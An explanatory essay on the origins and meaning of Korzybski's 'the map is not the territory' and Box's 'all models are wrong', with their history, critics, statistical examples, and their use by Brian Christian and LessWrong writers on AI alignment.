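# "The map is not the territory" and "all models are wrong" in writing on AI alignment

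## What Korzybski meant by "the map is not the territory"

"The map is not the territory" is a remark by Alfred Korzybski (1879–1950), a Polish-born engineer and independent scholar who settled in the United States. It means that a representation is different from the thing it represents, as a road map is from the roads or the word "water" is from water. The statistician George Box later made a related remark about scientific models, "all models are wrong". Writers on artificial intelligence (AI), including Brian Christian in *The Alignment Problem*, use such remarks to warn against trusting formal statements of what exists and of what people want.

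Several terms recur in writing on AI alignment, and the example of a man who wants to be healthier can explain them. He works from a model, a simplified representation of something that people use to describe, predict or decide. His model is that a body gains weight when it takes in more energy than it burns. He cannot measure his health directly, so he tracks his weight as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what he cares about. If he writes down "70 kilograms by June", he has a specification, the formal statement of a goal. If he looks for whatever lowers his weight most, he is doing optimisation, which means searching for the option that scores highest on a given measure. That search will turn up exercise, but also dehydration, which lowers his weight without making him healthier. Developers of AI systems also state goals as specifications, often as a reward function, a rule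 that gives each outcome a score. The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend and value.

Korzybski was writing about language, not goals or machines, and his claim about maps was more specific than the slogan that came from it.

### The three cities

Korzybski took an engineering degree in Warsaw, served with Russian army intelligence in the First World War and came to North America as an artillery expert, as Lance Strate recounts in *Between Two Worlds* (2010). He came to think that science had advanced quickly while politics and ethics had not, and he developed a system called general semantics to teach everyone the scientist's habit of checking words against facts.

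Korzybski set out the map comparison in a lecture to mathematicians in New Orleans on 28 December 1931. The lecture, *A Non-Aristotelian System and Its Necessity for Rigour in Mathematics and Physics* (1931), starts with a dispute over infinity and traces it to the verb "to be". He said the verb has four uses: it helps other verbs ("Smith is coming"), attaches a quality ("the apple is red"), asserts existence ("I am") and identifies one thing with another ("the apple is a fruit"). He wanted to abolish the last use because he thought it led people to treat the name as the thing itself.

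On the boat south, Korzybski had acted out the point by telling a fellow passenger that he would sit with great security on the word "chair", a perfectly solid word. He then sat on an actual ship's chair, which collapsed. He did not fall, and he said that he had never trusted the chair, though he hadn't noticed this. Bruce Kodish reprints the story in his biography *Korzybski* (2015).

In Korzybski's map example, Paris, Dresden and Warsaw lie in that order from west to east, but the map shows them as Dresden, Paris, Warsaw. Anyone who travels by it will waste effort and may come to harm in an emergency.

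The map gets the order of one of the three pairs of towns wrong. It correctly places Paris and Dresden west of Warsaw, but it wrongly places Dresden west of Paris. A traveller who uses it to go from Paris to Warsaw will set off in the right direction and get there, though they might not expect to pass through Dresden on the way. A traveller who uses it to go from Dresden to Paris will head east, away from Paris.

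In Korzybski's vocabulary, the map gets the structure wrong, meaning the pattern of relations among the parts. Let *f* assign each town its mark on the paper. The map preserves a relation *R* on the ground if *R*(*x*, *y*) holds between two towns exactly when a matching relation *R*′ holds between the marks *f*(*x*) and *f*(*y*). Here *R* is "west of" and *R*′ is "left of", and the match fails for one pair out of three. Three unlabelled dots in a row would fit the towns in any order, so similarity of structure means little until we know which dot stands for which town.

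Korzybski drew four propositions about maps from the example and then claimed that languages share all four characteristics.

| Maps | Languages |
|---|---|
| A map's structure may or may not resemble the territory's. | Languages have structure. Some split in words what nobody can split in fact, as "space" and "time" do; "space-time" does not. |
| Similar structures share logical characteristics: if a correct map puts Dresden between Paris and Warsaw, Dresden lies between them on the ground. | If a language's structure does not resemble that of the world and the nervous system, predictions made in it fail, and people fall back on trial and error. |
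| A map is not the territory. | Words are not the things they represent. |
| An ideal map would contain a map of itself, a map of that map, and so on without end. | People use language to speak about language. |

Korzybski built the rest of his argument on the claim that words are not things. He reasoned that objects, events and feelings therefore lie on "un-speakable" levels, and that whatever anyone says a happening "is", it is not that. But words and things can share a structure, so he concluded that structure is "the only possible link" between them and the only content that knowledge can have. The method that follows is to investigate the world first, then fit the language to it, and check the fit by testing predictions made in that language.

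The argument doesn't support the word "only". Words can differ from things and still be linked to them in other ways, and a map depends on one such link, the convention that the mark "Dresden" stands for Dresden. A weaker claim does hold up: once people have agreed on the labels, a map can still get the relations between places right or wrong, and the traveller depends on those relations.

Korzybski repeated the example in his main book, *Science and Sanity* (1933), adding a war and an urgent call for a doctor to show the stakes. The sentence behind the slogan is on page 58, where he wrote that a map is not the territory it represents, but if it is correct "it has a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness". People usually quote the first half, which is true of every map, including both the one with Dresden in the wrong place and the corrected one. Only the second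 half gives a traveller a reason to prefer the corrected map.

The sentence suggests a test, though Korzybski never wrote it out as a rule. A map is adequate for a particular use if it preserves the relations that use depends on. The faulty map is good enough for someone in Paris who needs only the direction of Warsaw, but it would mislead someone in Dresden who needs the direction of Paris. Judging a map by a particular use is an addition to Korzybski, who tied structure to usefulness but described maps simply as correct or incorrect.

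One can accept the test without accepting the system around it, which made very large claims, including that all analysis in mathematics is part of general semantics. In a 1958 letter quoted in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 23231* (1991), Bertrand Russell called the book "not very sensible" and its theories as a whole unsound, but granted that it contained things one could approve of.

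### Royce's map of England

The endless series of maps comes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce, in an 1899 passage that the map historian Matthew Edney (2026) reprints in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*. Royce asks the reader to imagine levelling a patch of ground in England and drawing on it a perfectly exact map of the country. Because the map is itself part of England, it must include a picture of itself, which must include a picture of that picture, and so on. If the map's scale is one to a thousand, the copy inside it is at one to a million and the next at one to a billion. The copies shrink toward the only point where the mark on the map lies exactly on the place it represents.

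Royce knew that nobody could build such a map. He used it to show how a single plan can generate an infinite series, and called it a "trivial illustration". Korzybski used it as a parallel for people's ability to make statements about statements, which he called self-reflexiveness. He argued that words such as "true" or "fact" apply at each level with a different content, and that paradoxes arise when people fail to distinguish the levels.

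Korzybski borrowed Royce's map but left out the condition that it contains itself because it lies in England, the country it depicts. An equally exact map of England kept in Boston would not need to contain itself. Language is like Royce's map, since people use words to describe words, but most maps are not part of the territory they depict. Korzybski may have sensed a difficulty here. In 1931 he wrote of what an ideal map "would" contain, and in 1933 he changed this to what it would include if it "could be ideally correct". Edney had long read the later wording as an admission that no map can be ideally correct.

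### Bell, and who had the phrase first

The mathematician Eric Temple Bell wrote "The map is not the thing mapped" in his book *Numerology* (1933). Korzybski quoted that book at the head of a chapter in *Science and Sanity* (p. 247), and people often say he took his own phrase from Bell.

The evidence points the other way, because Korzybski apparently met Bell's sentence when his own book was almost finished, well over a year after the lecture. Edney noticed that the quotation is set in crammed type, and that Korzybski added Bell's book to the list of references only after he had numbered the list in alphabetical order. The *Bibliography* of *Science and Sanity* supports this, since the numbered entries under Bell's name are three other titles. Edney wondered whether Bell had attended the lecture in New Orleans. According to Kodish, Bell was there and had read the paper beforehand. The two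 men had known each other for years. Kodish also prints a friendly letter of November 1926 in which Bell thanks Korzybski for gifts and says he looks forward to the next book.

Korzybski printed the lecture as a supplement to the 1933 book, using the book's abbreviations, so he had at least some opportunity to revise it. The abstract, which the American Mathematical Society received in November 1931, mentions structure as the link between words and things but doesn't mention a map. The evidence for the lecture's exact wording that December is therefore Korzybski's own printed text. Even so, the least likely possibility is that he took the comparison from Bell's book. Bell may have taken it from the paper, or both men may have found it elsewhere. Kodish points out that Russell had already explained structure using the relation of a map to a district and of a gramophone record to the music,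 and Korzybski drew heavily on Russell.

Bell's version is the clearer of the two. He uses the term isomorphism, which means sameness of structure without identity. If each man in a group is given a number, so that *P* is older than *Q* exactly when *P*'s number *p* is greater than *Q*'s number *q*, then anyone can tell who is older by looking only at the numbers. Nobody would conclude from this that *P* is a number, but Bell thought numerologists make that mistake when they say that things *are* numbers.

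He also made a point that Korzybski had left out. "Many maps are made for one and the same territory", he wrote, such as road maps and geological maps, and each has a purpose for which the others are useless. He also saw that a map can fail by omission. If a careless cartographer leaves out a precipice that cuts across the highway, the map still shows all the towns in the right order, but a motorist driving at night who assumes that the road continues between two of them will probably break his neck.

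### What Hayakawa left out

Most people who know the slogan owe it more to S. I. Hayakawa than to Korzybski. Hayakawa was an English professor whose popular book *Language in Action* appeared in 1939. He reduced Korzybski's propositions about maps to three and left out structural similarity. The three are that a map is not the territory it stands for, that a map does not represent all of the territory, and that people can make maps of maps indefinitely, "with or without relationship to a territory".

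Edney gives Hayakawa some credit because the new list is at least consistent, with maps standing for texts and descriptions throughout. Later writers quoted the list as if it were Korzybski's own, and the preface to the fifth edition of *Science and Sanity* gives a version that also leaves out the claim about structure. Kodish objects instead that Hayakawa kept translating the system back into terms Korzybski had rejected, such as "denotation" and "connotation". The structural claim did survive in a 1982 essay by William Dallmann, which Edney quotes. The essay gives the three short premises and then correctly adds that, for Korzybski, the only possible relation between map and territory is structural.

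The omission matters in practice. Every ordinary map is distinct from its territory and leaves things out, so neither point can help anyone choose between two maps. A reader with only Hayakawa's list has reason to be wary of maps in general, but not to reject a particular one.

### Bateson's question

In January 1970, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson gave the annual lecture in Korzybski's memory, *Form, Substance, and Difference* (Bateson, 1970). He asked what gets from the territory onto the map, and answered that differences do. If the land were uniform, the map would show only its boundary, the line where the uniformity ends. Mapmakers record differences, such as those in altitude or vegetation. A single piece of chalk contains an infinite number of differences, but the senses let through very few. Bateson called the ones that get through and have an effect information, and defined its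 elementary unit as "a difference which makes a difference".

A difference is a relation, so this is close to what Korzybski meant by structure. Bateson added that whoever measures the ground records only some of its differences. The map's key gives the rules for turning those differences into differences on paper. Without the key, a reader cannot tell which relations the map is supposed to preserve, let alone whether it preserves them.

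Bateson then argued that the mapmaker himself worked from a representation, the image on his retina, and that behind this image lies another representation. "The territory never gets in at all", he concluded, and the mental world is only maps of maps. Nobody could then compare a map directly with the territory, but Korzybski's structural test did not require that. He asked people to predict something and see what happened. Bateson's account allows for this, since a person acts on the maps he has and receives new data that depend on the action. Someone who follows the faulty map from Dresden to Paris will arrive in Warsaw, and he can discover the error even though he sees the station sign only through representations.

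### Edney's objections

Edney returned to these texts in March 2026 and says he felt insulted by the loose thinking about maps in them. One of his complaints is that Korzybski never settles what the map is a metaphor for. The map stands for a whole language when Korzybski says that a language with the wrong structure gives wrong predictions, but for a particular expression when he says that a word is not its object. Linguists distinguish between a language and its uses. Edney adds that a map is far more like a text than like a word.

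He is right, and the confusion seriously weakens Korzybski's larger programme, which condemned whole languages for having the wrong structure. English can state equally well that Dresden lies between Paris and Warsaw and that Paris lies between Dresden and Warsaw. Only the first statement matches the geography, and the error in the second is not a fault of English. So the test applies to particular maps and statements. A language or notation can instead be judged by whether it can express the relation that matters. A notation with no way to mark order could not record either claim about Dresden.

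Edney's broader objection is that Korzybski relies on the general public's naive idea of maps, which people who study or make maps don't share. On this idea, all maps are essentially alike, reduced pictures of the earth's surface for finding one's way, and a perfect map would be a perfect copy. Korzybski denies that maps are copies but keeps the perfect copy as his ideal, which is why Royce's map appealed to him. Edney thinks the slogan gets its force from the same idea, because it is a revelation only to people who half believed that maps ought to be territories.

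This is an objection to Korzybski's habit of calling maps correct or incorrect without considering their use, but not to the test once it includes Bell's point about purposes. A geological map is not a poor road map, and the test does not rank the two on a single scale or compare either with a perfect copy. It also does not need Royce's map or any claim about self-reflexiveness. It does still assume that there is a territory with a structure of its own to get right. *The map is the territory*, an essay in *Radical Philosophy*, identifies this belief in an objective reality prior to all representation as the common-sense philosophy contained in Korzybski's phrase. The assumption is harmless when the test is applied to the order of three cities.

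The test still works, but for fewer representations than Korzybski wanted. It suits those that people use to find their way, predict or decide, and is much less useful for a map drawn to decorate a wall or support a claim to a province. The hardest part of using the test is knowing which relations matter, which users must do before they can check whether the map preserves them. The relation that matters is obvious with Paris, Dresden and Warsaw. But Bell's motorist could have checked the order of every town on his route and found no fault with the map, because he had not thought to ask about precipices.

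## What Box meant by "all models are wrong"

George Box, a British statistician at the University of Wisconsin, described a routine for finding important things that a model leaves out. His models were equations that a scientist fits to data, such as a straight line relating a field's rainfall to its wheat yield.

Box (1976), in *Science and Statistics*, took it for granted that such equations are false. "In nature there never was a normal distribution, there never was a straight line", he wrote. The normal distribution is the bell-shaped curve that statisticians often assume their errors follow. People who assume normal distributions and straight lines still often get results that match the real world closely enough to use. Physicists do the same when they treat particles as having no mass.

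Box drew two conclusions from the premise that all models are wrong. The first is that a scientist can't reach a correct model by adding more and more to an incorrect one, so he should look for an economical description. Box called overelaboration and overparameterisation (giving a model too many parameters, or adjustable numbers) "often the mark of mediocrity".

That all models are wrong isn't quite a reason to prefer simple ones, because elaboration might still produce a better model even if it can't produce a correct one. *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building* (Box, 1979) gives three separate reasons. First, when the important part of the truth is simple, a simple model shows what a complicated one would hide. Second, models with fewer parameters usually give more precise estimates. Third, there is always something more to elaborate. Someone who allows for more extreme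 errors than the normal distribution predicts can still be told that the errors might be lopsided, that each might depend on the last, or that the chosen inputs might be wrong.

Box also concluded that the scientist must look for what is "importantly wrong", and should not worry about mice while tigers are on the loose. One of his tigers was serial correlation, in which each error resembles the one before it. The usual formulas assume independent errors, but a hundred monthly figures from an economy contain much less information than a hundred unrelated observations. Box mentioned a published analysis in which ignoring serial correlation had inflated the *t* values, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance, by an order of magnitude. Which errors are important depends on what the model is for, just as the relations that a map must preserve depend on the journey.

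### The sponsor and the critic

In Box's routine, the analyst proposes a simple model and acts as its sponsor, analysing the data as if the model were true. The analyst then becomes its critic, supposing that the model may be seriously faulty and looking for the fault in the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted model. If the analyst finds a pattern there, he revises the model and starts again.

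Suppose a scientist has fitted a straight line to some data. If the residuals are positive at both ends and negative in the middle, the real relation probably bends. A single very large residual suggests that something unusual happened when that measurement was taken. Box warned scientists not to fall in love with their models, as Pygmalion did with his statue, because they can learn only from errors they are willing to look for.

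The two parts require different calculations. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) called them estimation and criticism, and thought that statisticians had caused themselves much trouble by looking for a single kind of inference to do both. He illustrated the difference with ten trials of a process that either succeeds or fails. The analyst expects one success in five, about as firmly as if he had already seen four successes in 20 trials.

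If three of the ten trials succeed, Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence, in effect pools the two records. That makes 7 successes in 30, and the estimate moves from 0.20 to 0.23. If eight succeed, the result is 12 in 30, or 0.40. But under the model, the chance of eight or more successes was only about 0.0013 before the trials began. That figure gives the analyst good reason to suspect his starting belief or the assumption that the trials were independent. He could not have learned this from the estimate of 0.40, because he calculated it by assuming that the model was true.

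Box also expected the analyst to collect more data. He thought the most dangerous assumption in his field was the unstated one that an investigation stands still while somebody repeatedly examines one set of data. Even the aim of the investigation might change. In one experiment he described, chemists tried and failed to increase a product's yield, but discovered how to get the same yield in half the time. The manufacturer could then double its output without a costly extension to the plant.

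### Fisher's wheat

Box's example of parsimony came from Ronald Fisher, who worked at the Rothamsted agricultural station in England. Fisher wanted to know how rain at different times of the year affects the wheat harvest. He had 60 years of yields and divided each year's rainfall into 61 six-day periods. The obvious model gives every period a weight of its own:

yield = *a* + *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆₁*r*₆₁ + error

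Here *r*₁ is the rain that falls in the first period, and *w*₁ is how much an extra inch of rain in that period changes the harvest. With 61 weights and only 60 harvests, infinitely many sets of weights will reproduce every harvest exactly. We could fit the harvests just as exactly after shuffling them among the years, so the perfect fit is no evidence of how rain affects the harvest.

Fisher assumed instead that the weights change smoothly through the year along a fifth-degree polynomial:

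*w*ₜ = *c*₀ + *c*₁*t* + *c*₂*t*² + *c*₃*t*³ + *c*₄*t*⁴ + *c*₅*t*⁵

Six coefficients now determine all 61 weights, and sixty harvests are enough to estimate those six. Putting this formula into the model reduces each year's rainfall record to six sums: the total rain, the rain multiplied by *t*, the rain multiplied by *t*², and so on.

Fisher's fifth-degree polynomial only approximates how wheat responds to rain. The curve can change direction at most four times, so it blurs the effect of a single wet week just before the harvest. But it was simple enough for Fisher to see when in the year extra rain helps the crop and when it does harm.

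### Where the sentence comes from

The full maxim first appeared after the 1976 paper that people usually cite for it. Rick Wicklin of SAS (2025), in *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?*, found only the first half in that paper, where it appears twice. A later passage in the paper mentions assumptions "which we know are false but which we believe may be useful nonetheless". A writer could assemble the maxim from these passages with enough ellipses, but Wicklin thinks it would be deceitful to claim that the paper contains it.

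The full sentence is a heading on page 202 of the robustness paper, which Box presented at a conference in April 1978 and published in 1979. Box and Norman Draper repeated it on page 424 of their 1987 textbook, in a defence of polynomials as approximations. Some writers still misdate the sentence. For example, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) quote both halves in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* and date them to 1976.

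Under the 1979 heading, Box discussed the ideal gas law, *PV* = *RT*, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. No real gas obeys it exactly, but it is often a good approximation, and its form reflects a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. Box asked whether such a model is "illuminating and useful", and saw no need to ask whether it is true in the sense of being the whole truth. "All models are wrong" applies equally to Fisher's polynomial and to the useless model with 61 weights, so it gives no reason to choose one over the other.

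### Van der Laan's objection

In *Statistics as a Science, Not an Art* (2015), the Berkeley biostatistician Mark van der Laan wants his colleagues to stop quoting Box. He says that they cite the maxim proudly while choosing whatever model is convenient, such as a standard regression with a few "reasonable" variables. As a result, two leading statisticians with the same data and question will probably give different answers. Statisticians who stop caring whether a model is true also have little reason to spend time with the scientists who know how the data arose. He adds that nobody planning a flight to Mars would start from simplifying assumptions known to be false, because the astronauts would die.

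He also calls the maxim "complete nonsense", since a statistical model with no assumptions is always true. But he uses the word "model" differently from Box. For van der Laan, a model is the set of possibilities the analyst has not ruled out, and it is true if the real one is among them. An analyst who rules out nothing can't be wrong, but he hasn't described anything yet. Box meant a particular equation with a few unknown numbers, and such an equation can be false, so the two men can both be right under their own definitions.

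The Mars example is weaker than it looks, because engineers planning the flight would ignore the pull of distant stars, which is a false but harmless assumption. According to Alteryx, a software company that summarised the debate, two other statisticians replied to van der Laan with similar cases, including the three accounts of light that people still use in optics. The astronauts are in danger from false assumptions whose effects nobody has checked, and Box's routine requires the analyst to check them by acting as the model's critic as well as its sponsor. Someone who picks a convenient regression, reports the result and quotes the maxim has skipped that check.

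The complaint about conflicting answers is harder to dismiss. Box imagined ten competent teams working separately on one problem, with different first guesses about which variables matter, and thought they might well reach similar conclusions. But he was relying on each team to run new experiments that would expose its mistakes. Many statisticians have only one set of data, about patients or voters, and can't run the experiment again. If they revise the model until the residuals look clean, and then calculate their margins of error as if they had chosen the final model at the start, those margins will be too narrow. Van der Laan describes a worse version, in which the team tries one model after another until everyone likes the answer. Box's demand for criticism answers the charge that the maxim excuses any model, but that demand is much easier to meet in a laboratory than with records somebody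 else collected years ago.

### Parsimony and large neural networks

In his 1979 paper, Box named the number of parameters as one important measure of a model's simplicity. By that measure, modern neural networks are complex. A large one has billions of parameters, which are the adjustable weights on the connections between its units. Many networks, though often not large language models, have more parameters than training examples, yet still predict well on new ones.

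Such networks can also fit noise, as Fisher's 61 weights could fit shuffled harvests. In a well-known 2016 experiment, researchers trained image classifiers on pictures with random labels, and the networks fitted the labels. Networks of the same kind, trained on the correct labels, did well on new pictures, although Box's view of overparameterisation implies that a model flexible enough to fit pure noise should be useless.

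Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses polynomials to argue that this is neither mysterious nor peculiar to neural networks. Fisher stopped at the fifth degree, whereas Wilson allows a very high degree but penalises the higher terms more heavily. The fitting procedure minimises the misfit to the data plus a penalty, the sum of γʲ*w*ⱼ² over all the terms, where *w*ⱼ is the coefficient of *x*ʲ and γ is greater than 1. If γ is 2, a coefficient on *x*¹⁰ adds 512 times as much to the penalty as an equal coefficient on *x*. The procedure therefore uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-degree one and a fifteenth-degree one with such a penalty on three problems of different complexity. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the others for every amount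 of training data. Fisher could have kept all 61 weights by the same method, provided that he penalised curves that wiggle.

There is a theorem behind this. Before seeing the data, the analyst gives each possible rule *h* a share *P*(*h*) of his confidence, with the shares adding up to no more than 1. With *n* training examples, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every rule at once:

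error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √[(ln(1/*P*(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*]

If he gives larger shares to rules that take fewer bits to write down, ln(1/*P*(*h*)) is roughly 0.69 times the length of the compressed rule in bits. If a network trained on 50,000 examples can then be compressed to 8,000 bits, its error rate on new examples is, with 95% confidence, at most about 24 percentage points above its training error rate. The number of weights does not appear in the formula. Researchers have obtained much more useful guarantees, including one Wilson cites that limits the error of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

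Some philosophers of science doubt that simplicity explains the success. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that the classical theorems concern whole classes of models. If a class is too limited to fit just any data, a good fit from within it is evidence that the model will predict well. The newer explanations appeal instead to the simplicity of the single model that training happens to find. Sterkenburg and his co-authors argue that no theorem links that property to good prediction, and that the appeal to simplicity relies on an unstated assumption that nobody has defended.

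Wilson's bound is a theorem about single models, but it doesn't remove their worry. The bound holds whether the analyst gives the large shares to short rules or long ones, as long as he does so in advance. Favouring short rules helps only if short rules happen to fit the data. Wilson thinks they usually do, and cites evidence that both large networks and real-world data lean towards what is compressible. That is an empirical finding, and it might not hold in every field.

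So the number of parameters is a poor measure of simplicity, and Box's warning about overparameterisation is wrong as a general rule about prediction. But Box also preferred simple models because they are easier to understand. Dubova and colleagues distinguish between a model with few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables, and a model with little freedom to fit different data. A model can have many parts but little freedom, as in quantum electrodynamics, which has many theoretical parts but makes extremely precise predictions. Wilson's penalty limits the freedom of a model with many parameters, but it does not produce a model with few enough parts to understand, and Fisher wanted to understand the effect of rain as well as predict the harvest.

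Large networks also make the job of Box's critic harder. When a network reproduces every training example exactly, all its residuals are zero, so he has to test it on examples kept out of the training. These usually come from the same source as the training examples, and the theorem above assumes that new examples do too. If every harvest in the records came from a dry year, a network could predict the held-out harvests perfectly and still be badly wrong about a harvest in a wet year.

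## How Brian Christian and other alignment writers use the maxims

Brian Christian, an American author who writes about computer science, ends *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by reviewing the assumptions behind the AI systems he has described. One is that new cases will resemble old ones, the assumption that failed with the dry harvests. He is also concerned about models that change what they describe. A badly drawn map did not move Korzybski's cities, but a court or a police force can act on a faulty model until the world starts to resemble it.

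### The thermostat in the other room

Christian begins the conclusion on Christmas Eve at his father's house, where he woke up sweating. According to SuperSummary's *The Alignment Problem Conclusion Summary & Analysis*, the thermostat was in another room, which was open to the colder air of the house. The heating kept running to warm that room and overheated Christian's.

The territory in this story is the house, with a different temperature in each room. The map is the heating system's built-in assumption that every room is about as warm as the one with the thermostat. That assumption was wrong even if the thermometer was accurate. The temperature in the thermostat's room is a proxy for the comfort of everyone in the house, and the target on the dial is the specification.

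By the test derived from Korzybski, this map is good enough while all the doors are open and the rooms warm and cool together, but it fails when somebody shuts a door. Christian discovered the error because he was lying in his bedroom. The heating system had no sensor there, so it had no residuals for Box's critic to examine.

### What the models take for granted

Developers train a model on a sample and usually assume that the sample resembles the people the model will be used on. In a passage of *The Alignment Problem* quoted by SuperSummary, Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that there is always proportionately less data about minorities, so models tend to predict less accurately for them. A review from Hofstra University (2025) describes one of Christian's cases, in which Google Photos labelled two African Americans as gorillas, probably because its training pictures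 included too few people who weren't white. Collecting more pictures from the same source would not have helped much.

Christian also asks where developers get their labels, the answers attached to the training examples, which serve as "a stand-in for ground truth". Untangled's newsletter essay *‘AI Alignment’ isn’t a problem — it’s a myth* quotes the phrase. Christian's main example is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. It was right 61% of the time for Black and White defendants alike, but Black defendants were twice as likely as White defendants to receive a higher-risk rating and then not reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica, which found the disparity, also relied on arrest records. A model could match such records perfectly and still be wrong about crime, because they make a criminal who evades the police look low-risk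 and someone wrongly arrested look high-risk.

The assumption that the world will resemble the training data contributed to a death in 2018, when a self-driving Uber hit a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road. Christian discussed the case in a June 2021 interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times*, which CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* lists as "If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?" According to *Revisiting ‘All Models are wrong, some are useful’* (2022), a statistical consultant's blog post, Christian explained that the car's training data had included pedestrians and cyclists but nobody pushing a bicycle. American accident investigators found that the software repeatedly reclassified her and each time discarded the record of her earlier movement.

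The assumptions so far have been about what exists, but other systems need a model of what somebody wants. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes a person's behaviour and infers which reward the person seems to be pursuing. Christian objects (pp. 323–324) that such models typically rest on the assumption that "the human is an expert, not a pupil", even when they allow for some error.

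A little algebra shows why that allowance doesn't solve the problem. A common assumption is that a person picks option *a* with a probability proportional to exp(β*R*(*a*)). Here *R*(*a*) is how much the person values the option, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose an addict takes a drug on nine occasions out of ten and abstains on the other. Then

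exp(β[*R*(drug) − *R*(abstain)]) = 9

*R*(drug) − *R*(abstain) = ln 9 / β ≈ 2.2 / β

The difference is positive for any value of β. The system can treat the one abstention as a slip, but not the nine doses, so it concludes that the addict is better off with the drug. An assistant built on this model would fetch more of it, which is the danger in Christian's own example of addiction. To such a system, a child learning to walk would likewise seem to enjoy falling over. Christian himself guards against this sort of inference by opening a private browser tab for headlines, social media and other things he does "without necessarily wishing to do more of them" (p. 274).

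### Losing control to models

Developers also assume, in Christian's words, that "the model itself will not change the reality it's modeling". He says this is false in almost all cases. More broadly, he warns that people may lose control "not to AI or to machines as such but to models", by which he means "formal, often numerical specifications for what exists and for what we want".

The newsletter Untangled likens this to assuming that the map is the territory, though Christian doesn't mention a map in his sentence. Christian himself made the connection with Box in the interview with Klein. He said that machine-learning models are wrong in the way that all models are wrong, but that people have made them powerful enough to "enforce the limits of their understanding on the world".

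Brian Christian's warning applies to much more than AI. His website's page for *The Alignment Problem* describes models ranging from something that fits on a spreadsheet to systems that might deserve to be called artificial intelligence. A parole board can let a table of numbers on paper replace its own judgement, and Grabb (2024), in a review of the book, mentions that Illinois tried to improve its predictions of parole violations in 1927.

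The blog post on Box objects that people have always posed this danger, since they also act on incomplete pictures of the world, and the powerful impose theirs on everyone else. That is true, and it makes Christian's point one of degree. But a single model can repeat the same mistake in every court that uses it. Box could also write out his equations and study them, while the post notes that a neural network typically has no simple expression to read.

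Acting on a model can make it less accurate. A rule-based system trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that those with asthma were less likely than others to die. This was true because they received more intensive care. If a hospital had followed the rule and sent asthmatics home, they would have lost the care that was saving them. More of them would have died, and the hospital would have learned from those deaths that the prediction no longer held.

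With police data the mistake can stay hidden. Christian describes a feedback loop in which arrest records determine where the police go, which in turn determines the next arrest records (p. 76). For example, a city might have two districts with equal amounts of crime, and ten patrols that each make ten arrests a year wherever they are. If the city happens to send six patrols north and four south, it makes 60 arrests in the north and 40 in the south. A model trained on those figures predicts that 60% of next year's arrests will be in the north. The city again sends six patrols there, and the prediction comes true exactly.

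Box's critic would find no pattern in the residuals, because they are all zero. To expose the error, he would have to persuade the city to send five patrols to each district for a year. Each district would then have 50 arrests. The Lieber Institute's *Brian Christian’s The Alignment Problem* quotes a passage from the book in which Hardt draws a more general lesson. He says a trained model predicts the future on the condition that the future looks like the past, so it is "fundamentally the wrong tool for a lot of domains" in which people are trying to change things.

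The patrol model is still wrong about crime, however well it predicts arrests. Christian goes further in a passage from his conclusion, which Recto (2021) reproduces in *The Alignment Problem by Brian Christian*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks advised robot builders that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot should keep looking at its surroundings instead of relying on a stored description. Christian sees a dark side to the phrase, because the best model increasingly "stands in for the world itself". Adapting a remark of Hannah Arendt's, he says the danger is not so much that models are false as "that they might become true".

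A case from the book, quoted in Goodreads' *The Alignment Problem Quotes*, shows how that could happen. A company was considering a tool for screening résumés, and an audit found that the name "Jared" was one of the two factors the tool weighted most positively. The company didn't buy the tool. But if most employers had, Jareds would have got more of the jobs, and so more experience, and a later study might well have found that they make good employees.

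Institutions can't make everything fit their models, though. Schneier on Security's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024) uses James C. Scott's book *Seeing Like a State* to explain what happens when people manage the world through abstractions. Scott's first example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters cleared mixed woodland and planted rows of a single species, which suited their tables for estimating timber. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the tables, like the map Bell's motorist used, left out something that mattered, in this case the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile.

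So a model can "become true" in the respects an institution controls and still be dangerously wrong about what it omits. The forest example therefore suggests a practical reason to attend, as Christian asks readers to, to things that "are not easily quantified", a phrase highlighted in one of the reviews of *The Alignment Problem* on Book Marks.

### Yudkowsky's map of beliefs

On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, "the map" usually means what a person believes, and "the territory" means the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, founded the forum in 2009 and made the phrase common there. He has explained it with a test psychologists give children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. When the psychologist asks where Sally will look, very young children say the box, because that is where the marble is. Older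 children say the basket, because they understand that Sally has her own belief, which is now out of date.

Yudkowsky also treats uncertainty as part of the map. A tossed coin covered by someone's hand is already heads or tails. A guesser who gives heads a 50% probability is describing their own knowledge, and someone who has peeked can correctly give a different probability.

Forum members have compared Yudkowsky with Korzybski. Both argue that people should test their maps by making predictions, but Korzybski blamed the structure of language and hoped to reform the verb "to be", while Yudkowsky asks people to adjust particular beliefs to the evidence. Yudkowsky's version is easier to apply because a particular belief, such as one about a marble, can be true or false, and it avoids the trouble Korzybski got into by condemning whole languages.

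It also makes accuracy the main virtue of a map. *“The Alignment Problem” by Brian Christian*, a book review on LessWrong, illustrates this with word2vec, a program that turns each word into a row of numbers based on the words found near it. People can then do arithmetic with words, and "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "nurse". The reviewer grants that this is sexist but points out that most nurses are women, and says that if a language ignored that, "your map deviates from the territory".

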